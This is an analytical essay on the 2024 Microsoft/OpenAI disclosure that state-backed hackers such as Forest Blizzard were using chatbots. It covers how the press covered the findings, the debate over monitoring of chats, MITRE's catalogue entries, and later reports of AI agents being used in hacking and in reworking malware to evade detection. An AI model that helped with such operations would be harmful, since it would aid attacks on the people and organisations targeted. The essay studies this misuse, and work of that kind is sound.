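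That last use is the clearest contrast with 2024. A new detection used to delay hackers, because a programmer had to rework the malware before they could use it again. If agents can do this repeatedly, defenders lose much of that delay. Martin notes that phishing, stolen passwords and software flaws remain central to successful hacks. The change is therefore in speed and scale, though a gain in speed that large is hard to call incremental.

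Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and it can't rerun the campaign without AI to measure the difference. The report is evidence of what a capable group can do with a current model, but not of what most groups do. Anthropic found no use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in any of the hacking cases. Closing accounts probably hurts a group that depends this heavily on a model far more than it hurt Forest Blizzard in 2024, although the hackers had already stolen a great deal by the time Anthropic acted.

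In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to grade dangerous capabilities. A model at that level could remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level, but could not rule it out.

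The 2024 assessment was a fair description of GPT-4 as most people used it then, and nothing public suggests that Forest Blizzard got more out of it than some quicker research and a few scripts. Experiments published within weeks of the disclosure showed that the assessment already underestimated GPT-4 with tools, and it is out of date for the models of late 2026.

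## How the disclosure was received

### The headlines

Microsoft called what it had seen "early-stage, incremental moves", but some headlines were far more alarming. ITPro's headline was "Microsoft and OpenAI warn state-backed threat actors are using generative AI en masse ...", although the article began by saying only that the hackers were "attempting to use" it. TechRadar's headline, "Microsoft report claims US opponents are gearing up for an AI war", was even more alarming.

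The reports from OpenAI and Microsoft do not support "en masse", since the companies named five groups and gave no count of accounts. ITPro also overstated the findings on Forest Blizzard, writing that the satellite and radar questions gave the hackers valuable insights on potential targets. Microsoft had described an attempt to learn about satellite capabilities and did not mention targets.

The Associated Press story, by Frank Bajak, ran in Fortune under a headline about "offensive cyberattacks". The text was more careful, saying that the hackers had used the models, or tried to, to "mount or research" operations, and putting "attacks" in quotation marks. The Reuters story in Insurance Journal opened by saying that hackers from Russia, China and Iran were using the tools to "trick their targets". That fits the Iranian group, which drafted phishing emails, but neither company reported any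 deceptive messages from Forest Blizzard. The Record's *OpenAI shuts down accounts linked to 5 nation-state hacking groups* was closer to the reports and said early on that the companies had found no significant attacks.

Microsoft's own wording encouraged some of the alarm. It opened its post by saying that attacks had grown in speed, scale and sophistication alongside the adoption of AI, though its findings don't show that AI caused the growth. In its companion report, Microsoft wrote that all five groups were using language models "to augment cyberoperations", which is a strong way to describe Forest Blizzard's questions about radar.

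Bajak wrote that the activity came chiefly from Iran and North Korea, "and to a lesser extent Russia and China". Neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's report ranks the countries. If the order reflects how close the requests came to hacking, Russia's lower place is easy to defend, because the Iranian and North Korean groups wanted phishing material and the Iranians also wanted to disable antivirus software. China's lower place is harder to defend, because Microsoft reported that Charcoal Typhoon, one of the Chinese groups, had used the models for the kind of commands intruders need after breaking in.

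Reuters also asked the four governments for comment. Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for China's embassy in the United States, rejected "groundless smears and accusations against China" and called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. Russian, North Korean and Iranian diplomats did not immediately reply. The lack of an immediate reply is not an admission, and Liu's general denial is weak evidence either way.

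### The argument about spying

The disclosure also raised a question about the privacy of other ChatGPT users. In *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools*, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) argued that Microsoft and OpenAI could know what the hackers were doing only by spying on chatbot sessions. He added that this was no surprise and that the terms of service surely allowed it.

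Schneier was quoting the companion report, in a passage that names the five groups without explaining how Microsoft found them. In its main post, Microsoft explains that it started its search from infrastructure it already associated with the groups. Some of Schneier's readers had guessed this, including one who suggested that Microsoft had been watching the hackers by other means and noticed that they used a chatbot. Another compared the monitoring to the way email providers filter spam. A reader who called Schneier's post naive pointed out that AI services run automated classifiers that score each query for signs of crime or hacking, so an unusual cluster of scores could prompt a closer look without anyone reading chats at random.

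Microsoft's account refutes Schneier's claim that spying on chats was the only way to find these users, since an analyst watching a hacker's server can see it connect to OpenAI without reading any conversations. But Schneier was probably right that the companies looked at what these users typed. The connections are encrypted, so the traffic alone would not reveal that somebody had asked about regular expressions, or that the Iranian group had composed an email posing as an international development agency. Microsoft knew both, so someone must have seen the conversations, either in OpenAI's records or on machines the hackers used.

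OpenAI has not explained how it reviewed the accounts. It is unclear whether employees read the chats or software summarised them, and whether OpenAI gave Microsoft the text. OpenAI also has not disclosed how many other customers' accounts its investigators opened before they identified Forest Blizzard's. That number matters most to ordinary users, because hackers often connect through commercial VPN servers shared with many strangers.

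OpenAI's later reports leave little doubt that it examines suspects' conversations closely. In February 2026 it wrote that its primary evidence about a scam network in Cambodia was the inputs of the scammers themselves, a few of whom had asked ChatGPT for tax advice and given their occupation as "scammer".

Other critics accepted that the companies monitored chats but objected to the word "spying". They argued that cloud companies obviously watch what happens on their services, and that it is unfair to call something spying when everyone expects it. Schneier and Barath Raghavan replied in *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, an essay that ran in IEEE Spectrum before appearing on Schneier's blog in June 2024.

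Schneier and Raghavan take their answer from fisheries science. In 1995 Daniel Pauly described how each generation of researchers treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so they measured only the decline since then and missed the total loss. Schneier and Raghavan think the same has happened to privacy. Software used to run on computers that their owners controlled, but most now sends usage data back to a company, and people who grew up with this see nothing odd in it. In the United States the change can also weaken legal protection, because the Supreme Court ties the right to privacy to whether a person has a reasonable expectation of it. Schneier and Raghavan want regulators to work out what a healthy system would look like and set limits from that, as fisheries managers do for catches.

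This is a good reply to the argument from expectation, since people can come to expect almost anything. It does not address the infrastructure evidence, and the essay still calls spying on AI users the "natural conclusion". The comparison is also imperfect, because a biologist can estimate how large a catch a fish population can sustain, while how much monitoring is healthy depends partly on values. Even a strict privacy rule might let a company open a suspected military hacker's account when it has a specific lead. Scanning everybody's chats to find suspects is much harder to justify under such a rule, and the February reports don't reveal whether OpenAI found any of these accounts that way.

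### Who was to blame, and who stood to gain

Several security experts told the Associated Press that the AI companies had helped create the problem. Gary McGraw, co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, asked why the companies did not build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create".

Microsoft gave some grounds for suspicion by promoting Copilot for Security, its AI product for defenders, in the same post that described the hackers. It also recommended multifactor authentication (requiring a second proof of identity besides a password) and "Zero Trust" defences, which check every request, even from inside a network. This is standard advice, though Microsoft sells products for both.

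Microsoft sells security software, so it gains when customers are worried, but it was also OpenAI's largest backer and had strong reason to want OpenAI's models to look safe. The report served both interests by describing a threat that was serious enough to need attention but too small to discredit ChatGPT. These interests are a reason to want the figures that the companies withheld, though they are not evidence that the findings were false.

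McGraw's remedy would have done little to stop Forest Blizzard. A more secure model is harder to manipulate or to extract private data from, but as far as anyone has reported, the Russian officers only asked ordinary questions. Blocking those questions would have meant refusing to explain radar to any user.

Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security company Tenable, thought it was too late to argue about access. "Of course bad actors are using large-language models", he said, adding that the decision "was made when Pandora's Box was opened". Bajak quoted him alongside complaints that OpenAI had released ChatGPT too hastily and that competitors including Google and Meta had done the same. Yoran's point holds for open-weight models, but a company can still block identified users from the models it runs.

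Edward Amoroso, a professor at New York University and former chief security officer of AT&T, said the threat might not be immediately obvious, but that AI would "eventually become one of the most powerful weapons" in every state's military offence. The Russian campaign that Anthropic reported in September 2026 is a step in that direction, but the queries of 2024 were hardly evidence for his prediction.

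### Reactions among AI safety researchers

People worried about the dangers of advanced AI had been predicting this kind of misuse for some time. A post on two AI safety forums called the disclosure "very tangible evidence" of many of the risks they had flagged, such as spearphishing.

The disclosure shows that state hackers were using commercial chatbots, which had previously been mostly the subject of general warnings. It is weaker evidence of harm, because neither company linked a query to a victim. Forest Blizzard is also the worst of the five examples for the post's purpose, since it reportedly had not asked for help with phishing.

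One commenter was surprised that states would use OpenAI's products when they had their own capacity, and wondered how many of the users were really "state-adjacent" groups. That doubt is reasonable because "state-affiliated" is a loose label, but it applies less to Forest Blizzard, which prosecutors and several governments identify as a military unit. Even a military unit's staff may use a commercial tool because it is convenient.

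Another commenter found it suspicious that all the hackers came from rivals of the United States. The commenter suggested that somebody might have staged the activity, and that Microsoft could have impersonated all five groups without OpenAI finding out. The selection was one-sided, but Microsoft presented the five groups as a sample, and an American security company will naturally know most about the hackers who attack its own customers. To stage the activity, an impostor would have had to operate from machines that Microsoft had linked to each group, and nobody has produced evidence of that. It is fairer to doubt whether OpenAI had independently checked Microsoft's attribution.

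### The entries in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE's ATT&CK page on Forest Blizzard, last modified in May 2026, includes the February findings. MITRE writes that the group has used language models to gather information about satellite capabilities and to assist in "script development and deployment". For both statements, it cites only the two companies' posts of 14 February 2024.

The entries are more definite than their sources. MITRE files the satellite research under "Gather Victim Org Information", but neither company mentioned a victim organisation. It files the scripting under "Search Open Technical Databases", which covers looking up victims in public records such as domain registrations and has little to do with writing a script. The word "deployment" is also unsupported, since neither company reported that the group ran any of the scripts. These are small errors, but defenders use ATT&CK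 to compare groups and plan their defences, and few will read the more cautious originals.

Microsoft announced that it was working with MITRE to add nine labels to ATT&CK or to ATLAS, a related catalogue of threats to AI systems. The labels describe uses of language models, and Microsoft applied two of them to Forest Blizzard. But the group's ATT&CK page lists the 2024 queries under older headings, and its separate heading for obtaining AI covers only LAMEHUG, malware from 2025.

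In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. All 13,873 observations fitted a heading in MITRE's ATT&CK framework, but no heading covered a model that carries out an attack by itself. The Chinese operation that Anthropic detected in 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used only 30 techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk users. A list of techniques can record that Forest Blizzard used a model for scripts, but not how much of the work the model did. Anthropic is discussing the gap with MITRE.

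### What threat reports reveal now

OpenAI dates its public threat reporting from the February 2024 disclosure. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, or about two a month. That total includes scam and propaganda networks as well as hacking ones, so it is a poor measure of how much hackers use AI.

OpenAI's later reports are much more detailed than its one sentence on Forest Blizzard. In its February 2026 report, the company described a single romance scam over several pages, including who was behind it, how they approached victims and what they asked ChatGPT to do. It also said it could not verify the scammers' claims about their earnings.

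OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the company disclosed that the Russian operators wrote mainly in Russian and connected through VPNs, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there in 2024 either, so Forest Blizzard's officers would also have needed to hide their location if they were working from Russia. The 2024 reports don't mention how they connected. Even in 2026 OpenAI withheld some details, such as the names of the outlets that ran nearly 100 articles by the Iranian campaign's fake journalists.

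Martin, writing in The Record in September 2026, noted that Anthropic's latest report contained in-depth analysis and indicators of compromise, which he found lacking in OpenAI's reporting. These indicators are traces, such as server addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files, that defenders can search for on their own networks. Outsiders can also use them to test an attribution, which nobody could do with the OpenAI accounts in 2024. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the OpenAI report Martin linked to deals mostly with scams and propaganda, which leave fewer traces of this kind than malware does.

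Martin also observed that Anthropic gave no overall figures on the misuse it detects. Anthropic warns that its cases are not typical. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts, but these were only a subset of those the company investigated and banned, chosen because their activity was well documented, so the study doesn't provide overall figures either. A reader in 2026 can learn far more about a single operation than in 2024 but still can't tell how common such operations are.

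Fuller disclosure can bring companies bad publicity. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, expected some coverage of Anthropic's report to announce that hackers had used Claude without adding that the public knew only because Anthropic had investigated. He warned that if nobody rewards companies for sharing such findings or requires them to, "they'll stop". The "en masse" headline of 2024 is the sort of coverage he had in mind, although The Record led with the companies' action in both 2024 and 2026. The two companies' 2024 promises to keep publishing were voluntary, and OpenAI's applied only "when warranted".
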